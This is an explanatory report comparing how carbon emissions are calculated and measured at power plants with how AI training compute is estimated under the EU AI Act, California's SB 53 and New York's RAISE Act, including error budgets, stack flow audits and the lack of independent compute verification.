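# Calculating or Measuring: Carbon Emissions and AI Training Compute

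## What regulators need to know about emissions and training compute

Emissions accounting means working out how much carbon dioxide a source, such as a power plant, releases over a period, usually in tonnes per year. Compute accounting, a newer practice, means working out how many arithmetic operations went into training an AI model. In both fields, a regulator needs one number for a large industrial process and can get it either by calculating it from records of what went into the process or by measuring it with instruments while the process runs. Power plants have used both methods for decades. Training compute first appeared in law in the 2020s, and so far almost everyone calculates it.

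A plant's operator needs an annual emissions figure because each tonne may cost money. Under the European Union's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, the operator must hand over one allowance for every tonne the plant emitted that year, and allowances have a market price. At an illustrative price of €50 per allowance, the operator of a coal plant that emits 3 million tonnes owes €150 million, and a 1% error in the tonnage changes the bill by €1.5 million.

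Regulators can use training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, rather than to set a price as they can with carbon emissions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best first filter available because it correlates with what a model can do, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts. They also call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

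### Calculation and measurement

Calculation means working out a quantity from its causes. The operator of a coal plant starts with activity data, the measured amount of whatever causes the emissions, such as the tonnes of coal burned in a year, and multiplies it by an emission factor, the carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel or of fuel energy. If a plant burns 1 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it emits 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

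Measuring a quantity means placing an instrument where it occurs. At a power plant, a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) at the stack records the concentration and flow of the gas, and a computer calculates hourly emissions from these readings.

Every real method of determining emissions combines measurement and calculation. Calculating a plant's emissions from its fuel requires weighing the coal, and often analysing samples of it for carbon in a laboratory. A stack monitor calculates the mass of carbon dioxide from other measurements. One instrument typically infers the concentration of carbon dioxide from how much infrared light the gas absorbs, and another infers the speed of the gas, for instance from a difference in pressure. An equation then multiplies concentration by speed, by the cross-section of the stack and by a constant that converts volume to mass. A wrong figure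 for the stack's diameter therefore makes the "measured" result wrong, just as a wrong emission factor makes the calculated one wrong. For any method, regulators can usefully ask what the instruments measure and which numbers are taken on trust.

### Random error and bias

Suppose a stack emits exactly 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide every hour, and a monitor reads 97, 102, 104 and 97 over four hours. Each reading is off by up to 4 tonnes, but the average is exactly 100. This is random error, which falls on either side of the true value and averages out over many readings. Now suppose a technician has set up the flow meter badly, which adds 3 tonnes to every reading. The monitor reads 100, 105, 107 and 100, and the average is 103. This is bias, which pushes every reading the same way, so a thousand more readings would still average about 103.

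Over a year, a constant bias in hourly emissions readings distorts the total far more than random error of the same hourly size. If the random errors are independent and their typical size is *s*, the error in the sum of *n* readings is about *s* × √*n*. For a source that emits 100 tonnes an hour, the total over the 8,760 hours in a year is 876,000 tonnes. With *s* at 3 tonnes, the random error in that total is about 280 tonnes, or 0.03 per cent. A bias of 3 tonnes an hour adds up to 26,280 tonnes, or 3 per cent. At €50 a tonne, the random error is worth about €14,000 and the bias about €1.3 million.

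Calculations can also be biased, though less visibly. If an operator applies one emission factor to a whole year's coal and that factor is 3 per cent too high, the calculated emissions will be 3 per cent too high, however accurately the coal is weighed. The readings alone don't reveal bias, because those from a badly set flow meter scatter just as much as those from a good one. Detecting it requires an independent comparison, either with a reference instrument or with a second method that relies on different assumed values.

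### Parameters, tokens, GPUs and FLOP

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a design called the architecture. Training runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its output. For a language model, the data are text, which software first splits into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Processing each token during training requires multiplications and additions that involve the parameters. The number of operations therefore grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times their product.

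A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or addition, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractional parts, much like scientific notation. Most of the operations in AI training run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these chips were first made for rendering graphics and became the main hardware for modern AI from about 2010 to 2012.

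People often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP per second, a speed. The two differ as tonnes differ from tonnes per hour. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a GPU with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for a common number format. At that speed, it executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. By the same arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 53,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because no chip sustains its peak speed.

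An architecture-based estimate calculates training compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. A GPU-time estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved in training. Both methods combine records with assumptions, as does calculating carbon emissions from fuel use. Hardware metering, which is still a proposal and not yet a regulatory tool, would record operations, or a physical trace of them such as power, on the chips while they run. If a developer using the GPU-time method assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the chips achieved 35 per cent, it overstates the run's compute by a seventh, however long the run lasts.

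### The thresholds in law

Several jurisdictions, including the European Union, California and New York, now attach legal duties to training compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of these three, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute (European Commission, *Article 51*, online text consolidated at 27 July 2026). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack.

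The European compute threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size of the data set in tokens (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. As of July 2026, it was still 10^25.

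California and New York both set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the amended text of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate website, uses the same words. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

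California and New York differ more in procedure than in scope. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their identity, owners and contacts. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

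SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to Infobae. Congress could still displace parts of these state laws. As of late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none was a statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also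 set its threshold at 10^26 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The wording of a compute threshold matters as much as the exponent, because it determines the reportable compute, meaning the executed operations that must count towards a model's total. California and New York both count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications by the developer. The AI Act's explanatory recital, which Heim and Koessler quote, also includes the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by models). The state definitions do not mention synthetic data, so the same model can correctly have one total under the AI Act and another under state law.

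Heim and Koessler advised counting only the first large training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent more compute. The largest increase they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 per cent. Those figures date from 2024. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the legislators' broader definition looks safer.

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model and *intends* to use more than 10^26 operations. Nobody can measure operations that have not yet happened, so at that stage the total can only be calculated.

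### A price per tonne and a yes-or-no threshold

A carbon price and a compute threshold require different kinds of accuracy. Emissions schemes also use thresholds to decide which plants to include (the EU system covers combustion plants above 20 megawatts of thermal input), but once a plant is included, every tonne counts the same. An error of 10,000 tonnes costs as much at a plant that emits 1 million tonnes as at one that emits 5 million. With a compute threshold, an error matters only if it changes whether the threshold is met.

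Suppose a developer estimates that training a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The true figure then lies between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. That range is too wide for a carbon market, but it is narrow enough for the AI Act, because all of it lies above the Act's threshold of 10^25. It doesn't show whether the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York.

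Heim and Koessler considered the exact counting method not critical, because the compute behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is fair for a company whose next model will exceed the threshold by a wide margin. It is much less convincing for a company that ends up just below the threshold, and some companies have a reason to end up there. This incentive is concentrated near the threshold, whereas a price on emissions gives every operator a reason to lower its total a little.

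Emissions are also more directly linked to harm than training compute is. Carbon dioxide itself warms the climate, and a tonne has the same effect whichever plant emits it. Training operations do no harm in themselves, and two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do. Past a certain point, a regulator therefore learns little more about risk from a more exact count of operations, although the count may still determine whether the law applies.

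### Who supplies the figure

Companies regulated for carbon emissions or training compute produce their own figures. In the EU carbon market, an accredited verifier independent of the operator must examine each annual emissions report. Training compute has no equivalent check yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Its American example was Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order that used a threshold of 10^26 operations and was revoked in January 2025.

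The later California and New York laws require even less on this point. Their transparency reports must include a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, among other things, but need not include a compute figure. A developer works out privately whether it has crossed 10^26. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sensibly advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, so the evidence is in the company's own records. New York could change this without a new statute, since the RAISE Act lets the office that administers it decide what further information a disclosure statement must contain.

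Officials know of the gap. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe verifying declared and undeclared training runs as an open challenge. One possible remedy they list is to check whether different ways of estimating the same run agree. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must then consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

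## Calculating emissions from fuel data

A power plant releases carbon dioxide because carbon in its fuel combines with oxygen from the air. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, so an operator who knows how much carbon went in can calculate the emissions without an instrument in the stack. The IPCC (2006), the UN's climate science panel, puts the share of carbon that burns at 99 to 100 per cent in its guidelines for national inventories. Operators run their boilers to get as much energy as possible from the fuel, which also turns as much carbon as possible into carbon dioxide.

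### The standard formula

The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

CO2 = fuel quantity × heating value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The fuel quantity is the year's consumption in tonnes of coal or cubic metres of gas. The heating value is the energy that each tonne or cubic metre releases. The emission factor here is the emissions per unit of that energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns, from 0 to 1. The consolidated text of the EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) prescribes this formula for combustion under the name "standard methodology".

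Take a plant that burns 1 million tonnes of coal a year. Each tonne releases 25 gigajoules (GJ) of energy, each gigajoule comes with 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide, and all the carbon burns:

1,000,000 tonnes × 25 GJ per tonne = 25,000,000 GJ

25,000,000 GJ × 94.6 kg per GJ × 1 = 2,365,000,000 kg

The plant emits about 2.37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €50 a tonne, the operator owes about €118 million.

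Assuming full oxidation can be expensive. *Carbon trading in the European Union* (Graham, 2016), a presentation from the power company Uniper, gives an oxidation factor of about 0.98 for British coal plants. Using that factor lowers the example plant's calculated emissions by 47,300 tonnes and its bill by about €2.4 million, easily enough to pay for some laboratory tests on ash.

The formula covers only carbon from the fuel. Many coal plants remove sulphur from their flue gas with limestone, which releases additional carbon dioxide and produces gypsum. Under the EU rules, the operator can calculate these emissions from the amount of gypsum, at 0.2558 tonnes of carbon dioxide per dry tonne. If the example plant produces 50,000 tonnes of dry gypsum, the operator must add about 12,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the plant's total, an increase of 0.5 per cent.

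### The mass balance

A mass balance leaves energy out and counts the carbon itself:

CO2 = (carbon entering the site − carbon leaving in products, ash and other materials) × 3.664

Multiplying a weight of carbon by 3.664 gives the weight of carbon dioxide it forms. The coal in the example is about 64.55 per cent carbon, so 645,500 tonnes of carbon enter the plant. Suppose the plant sends away 150,000 tonnes of ash, and 5 per cent of it is unburned carbon. Then 7,500 tonnes of carbon leave in the ash, 638,000 tonnes leave as gas, and the plant emits about 2.34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The standard formula gives the same answer with an oxidation factor of 0.988, so a power plant gains little from switching methods.

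If a metal works takes in 100,000 tonnes of carbon and sells metal that contains 5,000 tonnes of it, treating all the carbon as burned would overstate emissions by 18,320 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU regulation therefore requires a mass balance for the carbon dioxide from making primary aluminium, and for most other metals when carbon stays in the output. Steelmakers and oil refiners may choose to use one.

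The subtraction gives an imprecise result when most of the carbon stays in the product. Suppose a chemical plant takes in 100,000 tonnes of carbon and ships out 80,000 tonnes in its products, and knows each figure to within 1 per cent. The remaining 20,000 tonnes are uncertain by about 1,300 tonnes, or more than 6 per cent.

### Where the inputs come from

An operator can weigh coal on the conveyor to the boiler, or it can calculate the coal burned from delivery and stock records. For the second method, it starts with the year's deliveries, subtracts any coal sent elsewhere, adds the stock at the start of the year and subtracts the stock at the end. If the example plant received 1.02 million tonnes and its stockpile grew from 200,000 to 220,000 tonnes, it burned 1 million tonnes.

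British coal plants weigh deliveries on road and rail weighbridges, with an uncertainty of ±0.5 per cent according to Graham. Stockpiles cannot be weighed, so surveyors calculate their mass by multiplying measured volume by measured density. Gas plants have an easier task because they have no stockpile to survey and they meter their gas to the standard used for billing. They determine its carbon content with a gas chromatograph, which separates the gas into its components.

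For coal, staff sample the deliveries and a laboratory tests the samples for heating value, carbon or both. Sampling is difficult because a few kilograms have to represent a trainload of lumps, dust, stone and water. EU operators that rely on laboratory values need the regulator's approval for their sampling plan and must normally use an accredited laboratory. They can apply each result only to the delivery or batch that the sample represents. To determine the oxidation factor, British operators can analyse monthly samples of fly ash and bottom ash for leftover carbon.

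Fuel data can be checked largely because people buy and sell fuel. If the scale is wrong, either the coal supplier or the power plant loses money. National law also limits the error of many scales and meters used in trade. The EU regulation accepts invoices as evidence of fuel quantity when the buyer and seller are independent. An operator that reported less coal than it burned would have to explain why its report didn't match the supplier's invoices, and probably its own electricity sales. At 38 per cent efficiency, the example plant would generate about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, and it would be hard to generate that much electricity with much less coal.

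### Default and plant-specific factors

An operator without laboratory results can take the heating value and emission factor from a published table. The 94.6 kg per GJ in the example is the IPCC's default for "other bituminous coal", which includes much of the coal burned to raise steam. The EU adopted the same number in its table of standard factors in the Official Journal of the European Union (2012).

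The default emission factor is much safer to use than the default heating value. The IPCC gives the emission factor a 95 per cent interval of 89.5 to 99.7 kg per GJ, or about 5 per cent either way. Its default heating value for the same coal is 25.8 GJ per tonne, with an interval of 19.9 to 30.5, so a particular coal could fall 23 per cent below the default or 18 per cent above it. Stone and water in coal add weight but no carbon, so they lower the carbon and the energy per tonne together and barely change the ratio between them. The formula therefore converts tonnes of coal to energy first, instead of multiplying them by a single factor. If the example plant used the default of 25.8 instead of its own 25, it would overstate its emissions by about 76,000 tonnes, or 3.2 per cent.

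Emission factors also depend on which heating value a table uses. The American table *Default CO2 Emission Factors and High Heat Values* lists 93.28 kg per million British thermal units for bituminous coal, or about 88.4 kg per GJ. This is about 7 per cent below the IPCC factor, mostly because the American table uses the gross heating value, which includes the heat in the water vapour that combustion produces, while the IPCC uses the net value, which excludes it. The net value is about 5 per cent lower for coal and 10 per cent lower for natural gas. An operator who multiplies a gross heating value by an IPCC factor therefore overstates a coal plant's emissions by about 5 per cent.

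### How large the errors are

*Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Quick, 2014) gives the most useful error budget for coal. To compare fuel calculations with stack monitors, Quick calculated each plant's 2009 emissions from the fuel records that American plants file with the government, then estimated the error in each step.

Delivery scales contribute an uncertainty of ±0.25 per cent. For a typical shipment, sampling the coal and measuring its heating value each contribute about ±1.0 per cent. A stockpile survey has an uncertainty of about ±5 per cent, which becomes ±7.1 per cent for a stock change because the change depends on two surveys. Emission factors calculated for each plant from the origin and quality of its coal contribute ±1.3 per cent, compared with ±2.3 per cent for factors based only on the coal's rank, such as bituminous or lignite.

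Over a year, the random errors in weighing, sampling and heating value shrink with the square root of the number of shipments, but the error in the emission factor is a bias and stays the same. The table applies Quick's figures to a plant where stock changes account for 5 per cent of the coal burned.

| Source of error | One shipment | 100 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery scales | ±0.25% | ±0.03% |
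| Taking the sample | ±1.0% | ±0.1% |
| Measuring the heating value | ±1.0% | ±0.1% |
| Stock change | ±0.36% | ±0.36% |
| Plant-specific emission factor | ±1.3% | ±1.3% |
| Combined | ±2.0% | ±1.4% |

After 100 shipments, almost all the remaining error comes from the emission factor. If the plant used a factor for its coal rank instead, the combined error would be about ±2.3 per cent.

Across the 210 plants, Quick found a minimum annual error that averaged ±1.6 per cent and ranged from ±1.3 to ±7.2 per cent. The error was largest at plants whose delivery and consumption records differed most, so that stock adjustments had to account for much of the coal. Some of those differences may exist only because the records did not consistently include coal that reached plants through terminals and transfer stations.

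Quick's remedy was to test the carbon content of each shipment. A single test has a random error of ±2.5 per cent, compared with ±1.3 per cent for the emission factor it would replace, but the test's error averages out, falling to ±0.25 per cent after 100 shipments. Quick estimated that testing would reduce the average minimum error from ±1.6 to ±1.0 per cent, and that testing all roughly 23,300 shipments in the 2009 data would have cost about $4.7 million. British plants in the EU carbon market were already testing for carbon when Graham described their practice. He put the uncertainty in carbon content at ±0.9 per cent for one sample and below ±0.5 per cent for many samples combined.

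Quick's totals are minimums because they leave out several possible biases. For example, if surveyors misjudge the ground level under a stockpile, they misjudge its volume. Ignoring unburned carbon overstates emissions by an estimated 0.3 to 4.4 per cent, and ignoring the carbon dioxide from sulphur removal understates them by 0.4 per cent on average.

The stockpile term also looks too small. Quick applied ±7.1 per cent to the change in stock, but the error in a survey depends on the size of the whole pile. Two surveys of a 200,000-tonne pile, each accurate to ±5 per cent, leave the change uncertain by about 14,000 tonnes, even if the pile hasn't changed. For the example plant, that is 1.4 per cent of the year's coal, about as much as the emission factor contributes. Graham's figure for British stockpiles, below ±2.5 per cent, would halve that uncertainty. The error cancels out over time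 because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. An operator that overestimates the pile in December reports too little coal burned that year and too much the next.

A well-run plant can do better than Quick's average. *EU Emission Trading Related CO2 Monitoring in Power Plants* (Majanne, Korpela and Uotila, 2014) examines a Finnish plant that burned pulverised coal and weighed it on the way to the boiler. The plant's official reports gave the uncertainty of the fuel calculation as ±1.2 per cent, within the EU's limit of ±1.5 per cent for large plants.

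### Where fuel data work badly

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the sample, and some fuels are very hard to sample. Municipal waste is the clearest example. For its non-biomass part, such as plastics, the IPCC gives a default heating value of 10 GJ per tonne, with an interval of 7 to 18, and an emission factor of 91.7 kg of carbon dioxide per GJ, with an interval of 73.3 to 121. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of this waste, and multiplying the two high ends gives 2.2. The IPCC gives no default heating value for industrial waste.

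An incinerator operator also has to distinguish fossil carbon from carbon in food, paper and wood, because the EU scheme counts emissions from qualifying biomass as zero. If the operator puts the fossil share at 50 per cent and the true share is 60 per cent, the reported emissions are a sixth too low. Majanne and colleagues saw the same difficulty in power plants that burn several fuels at once, some of them uneven and low-quality.

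Industrial gases can also vary widely. Blast furnace gas has a default heating value of 2.47 megajoules per kilogram, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.0. The mixture sent to a flare (an open flame that burns off unwanted gas) can change from hour to hour. At the lowest level of accuracy, the EU rules let operators treat flare gas as pure ethane, a deliberately cautious assumption.

A fuel's carbon content does not help in calculating nitrous oxide emissions, because the gas contains no carbon. These emissions depend on the technology and operating conditions, so the IPCC does not give emission factors based on fuel alone for gases other than carbon dioxide. The EU requires continuous measurement of nitrous oxide from the industrial processes it covers.

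Calculation can still work for such gases if the operator records the condition that produces them. Aluminium smelters release perfluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, during disturbances called anode effects. The EU regulation lets a smelter calculate these emissions from the minutes its cells spend in anode effects, its aluminium output and an emission factor. A smelter that uses its own factor must establish it by measurement at least every three years, to within 15 per cent.

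## Measuring emissions in the stack

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) records gas concentration and flow in the stack, so an operator can work out a plant's emissions without data on its fuel. Technicians can check the concentration reading every day against bottled gas of known concentration. They can't check the flow reading in the same way, because nobody can send a known quantity of flue gas up a stack several metres wide. Most doubts about the method therefore concern the flow reading.

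### From readings to tonnes

For each hour, a computer multiplies three numbers:

CO2 per hour = CO2 concentration × gas flow × density of CO2

Suppose the example coal plant releases 1.5 million normal cubic metres of gas an hour, and 12 per cent of that volume is carbon dioxide. A normal cubic metre is the amount of gas that fills a cubic metre at 0 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure. At those conditions, a cubic metre of carbon dioxide weighs about 1.963 kg:

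1,500,000 m³ × 0.12 = 180,000 m³ of CO2 per hour

180,000 m³ × 1.963 kg per m³ = about 353,000 kg, or 353 tonnes per hour

If the plant runs like this for 6,700 hours in a year, it emits about 2.37 million tonnes, the same total as in the fuel calculation. In practice the rate changes from hour to hour, and the computer adds up the hourly results. The American regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023), weights each hourly rate by the fraction of that hour the plant ran, so a boiler that starts at 10:45 adds 15 minutes of emissions.

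The flow monitor measures hot gas, which takes up more room than the same gas at 0 °C. Bryant, Johnson and colleagues report in *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions* (2018), a workshop summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that flue gas in the stack is around 50 °C. If the example plant's stack is 7 metres wide and the gas rises at 12.8 metres per second, about 1.77 million cubic metres pass the monitor each hour. At 0 °C, the same gas would fill 1.5 million cubic metres. A thermometer that reads 10 °C too high would make the calculated emissions 3 per cent too low, and a pressure gauge that reads 1 per cent too high would make them 1 per cent too high.

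The density must refer to the same temperature as the flow. Environment Canada's *Reference Method for Source Testing* uses 1.8 kg per cubic metre, which is right for gas at 25 °C. An operator who applied that figure to flow at 0 °C would understate emissions by 8 per cent.

Some readings also need correcting for water vapour. Some analysers dry the gas before they measure it, which raises its share of carbon dioxide. If 12 per cent of the example plant's stack gas is water vapour, a dry analyser reads 13.6 per cent carbon dioxide instead of 12. The flow monitor still measures the wet gas, so the computer must multiply the dry reading by 0.88. Without that step, the plant would report nearly 14 per cent too much carbon dioxide.

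All these corrections depend on the basic flow reading. If the flow monitor reads 5 per cent high all year, the example plant reports about 371 tonnes an hour instead of 353. That adds about 118,000 tonnes to the annual total, so at €50 a tonne the operator overpays by €5.9 million. If the monitor reads 5 per cent low, the operator underpays by the same amount.

### The concentration analyser

The operator checks the analyser by feeding it gas from a cylinder of known composition and comparing the reading with the label. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires this every day. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) describes how the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide analysers in the same stacks are tested daily with two reference gases and quarterly with three, at low, middle and high concentrations.

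According to Quick's *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, the analyser must agree with the reference gas to within one percentage point of carbon dioxide at each daily calibration. For a plant whose gas is 12 per cent carbon dioxide, that allows an error of 8.3 per cent on any one day. If the errors are independent from day to day, they average out over the year. The example plant's 6,700 operating hours equal about 279 days, so the error in its annual total is about 8.3 ÷ √279, or 0.5 per cent. Quick estimated an error of 0.8 per cent for the plant with the fewest readings in his data.

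If a cylinder's label is 1 per cent too high, every reading will be about 1 per cent too high until someone replaces the cylinder, and averaging the readings will not remove the error. The main protection is a chain of comparisons that leads back to a national standard. NIST has certified more than 19,000 gas mixtures since 1992, and gas companies use them to prepare the cylinders that plants buy. *A Best Practices Guideline for Understanding and Minimizing Uncertainty* (2015), from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, also advises plants to cross-check each new cylinder.

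Leaks also cause bias, because outside air dilutes the sample on its way to the analyser. EPRI recommends injecting the reference gas alternately at the probe in the stack and directly at the analyser. If only the gas injected at the probe gives a low reading, the fault is in the sampling line.

### The flow monitor and its audit

About two-thirds of stack flow monitors are ultrasonic, according to EPRI. Two devices on opposite sides of the stack, one higher than the other, send pulses of sound to each other. The pulse going up with the gas takes less time than the pulse going down against it, and the computer calculates the gas's speed from the two times. In the example stack, with the devices set at 45 degrees and sound travelling at about 350 metres per second, each pulse takes just under 30 milliseconds and the two times differ by about 1.5 milliseconds.

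Ultrasonic monitors also have a daily check, at zero and at a higher value, but it tests the equipment, not its reading of a known flow. Quick points out that direct calibration would require a huge known volume of flue gas, and no such standard exists. Instead, testers measure the flow by another method once or twice a year, in a relative accuracy test audit.

The testers push a pitot probe, a tube with small openings, through a hole in the stack wall. The most common type, the S-probe, has one opening facing the flow and another facing away. Faster gas produces a larger difference in pressure between them, and a calibration factor converts the difference to speed. The testers repeat the measurement at set points along two perpendicular lines across the stack, average the speeds and multiply by the stack's cross-sectional area to get the flow rate. The operator then adjusts the ultrasonic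 monitor to match that rate.

After that adjustment, the monitor can be no more accurate than the audit. Bryant and colleagues warn that a monitor can agree with the audit year after year and still be quite inaccurate if the testers always use the same kind of probe in the same flow. A chance error in the audit also becomes a bias in the monitor. If the testers measure 2 per cent too much, the adjusted monitor will read 2 per cent too much for thousands of hours, until the next audit.

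According to NIST's *Making Smokestack Emissions Tests Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2017), no rule requires anyone to calibrate the pitot probes, and testers often assume a factor of 0.84 instead. The quality of testers also varies. At a workshop summarised by Bryant and colleagues, one speaker quoted the EPA's view that unqualified and poorly trained testers were routinely working, partly because plants often hired the lowest bidder. Another speaker said that only 16 of more than 350 testing companies were accredited.

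Government inspectors rarely see the equipment themselves. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the agency's automatic screening of reported data worked well, but that the agency had carried out field audits at only 16 of more than 1,000 facilities between 2016 and June 2018. Software can detect a missing test or an impossible value, but not an audit that measured the wrong flow and recorded a complete, plausible result.

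### Swirl and slow gas near the wall

Flue gas usually turns a sharp corner as it enters the stack, which makes it swirl. Fans and changes in duct width disturb the flow further. The swirl persists even in tall stacks. The gas moves sideways as well as upwards, but only the upward motion carries carbon dioxide out of the stack.

An ultrasonic monitor with a single path cannot separate the two motions. It measures the speed of the gas along the path between its devices and assumes that the gas is moving straight up. With the path at 45 degrees, any sideways speed in the direction of the path adds directly to the result:

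reading = upward speed + sideways speed along the path

If the gas in the example stack rises at 12.8 metres per second and also moves sideways at 2 metres per second, the monitor reads 14.8, which is 16 per cent too high. If the sideways motion runs the other way, the monitor reads 10.8. A second path that slopes in the opposite direction would give 10.8 in the first case, and the average of the two paths would be the correct 12.8. This arrangement, called the X-pattern, works best when the sideways flow is the same along both paths.

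Pitot probes have a related problem. Gas that follows a spiral at 20 degrees from the vertical travels 6 per cent faster along its spiral than it rises. A tester can find the direction of the swirl and correct for it by rotating an S-probe about its own length. But rotation does not reveal whether the gas tilts along the length of the probe, towards or away from the wall. In NIST's wind tunnel, a tilt of 10 degrees produced an error of about 5 per cent when the researchers assumed the usual factor of 0.84.

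Friction also slows the gas near the wall. If the testers take no readings in this slow layer, they overestimate the average speed. In a stack 7 metres wide, the outer 10 centimetres make up 5.6 per cent of the area. If the gas there moves 25 per cent slower than the testers assume, they overstate the flow by about 1.4 per cent.

The EPA's original audit procedure, Method 2, did not account for swirl or the slower gas near the stack wall. Quick writes that some plants audited this way reported implausibly high sulphur dioxide emissions, and that the EPA then approved modified methods. In his 2009 data, plants that used only Method 2 still reported more carbon dioxide than their fuel records implied. EPRI recommends that testers always measure the slowdown near the wall and take readings at 48 points, because 12 points will probably miss some of the variation across the stack.

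### NIST's research on flow

NIST built a stack simulator to test instruments against a known flow. The simulator is a horizontal pipe 1.2 metres wide, about a tenth the width of a power plant's stack, and it carries air instead of flue gas. The air first passes through a straight section, where a meter with eight ultrasonic paths measures the flow to within 0.7 per cent. It then turns a sharp corner, which creates the swirl and uneven speeds of a real stack, and reaches the instruments being tested. Because no air escapes between the meter and the instruments, researchers can compare each instrument's reading with the known flow.

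Bryant and colleagues describe one set of tests that used three kinds of probe for a 12-point audit. The prism and spherical probes each have five openings and can measure tilt as well as swirl. The last column of the table applies each error to the example plant, assuming that its stack behaves like the simulator and its operator adjusts the monitor to match the audit.

| Probe and procedure | Error in flow | Error in the example plant's annual CO2 |
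|---|---|---|
| S-probe, uncalibrated, rotated | +6.7% | +159,000 tonnes |
| S-probe, calibrated, rotated | +4.3% | +102,000 tonnes |
| Prism probe, rotated | +3.6% | +85,000 tonnes |
| Spherical probe, rotated | +1.3% | +31,000 tonnes |
| Spherical probe, not rotated | −0.8% | −19,000 tonnes |

Calibrating the S-probe removed only about a third of its error, so most of the improvement came from changing the probe. The ranking of the two five-hole probes is less certain. EPRI had earlier concluded that the prism probe gave consistently lower uncertainty than the spherical probe, but NIST found that the spherical probe's calibration depended much less on gas speed. These results are also for one flow pattern, and another stack could produce a different bias.

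The last row shows NIST's new "non-nulling" technique. Testers calibrate the probe more thoroughly in a wind tunnel beforehand, so they don't need to rotate it at every point to find the direction of the flow. *Faster, More Accurate, Stack-Flow Measurements* (Johnson, Shinder and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in a working coal plant's stack, where the technique agreed with the slower one to within 0.3 per cent at gas speeds of 7 and 16 metres per second. That is good evidence that testers can stop rotating the probe, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because both techniques used spherical probes and could share an error.

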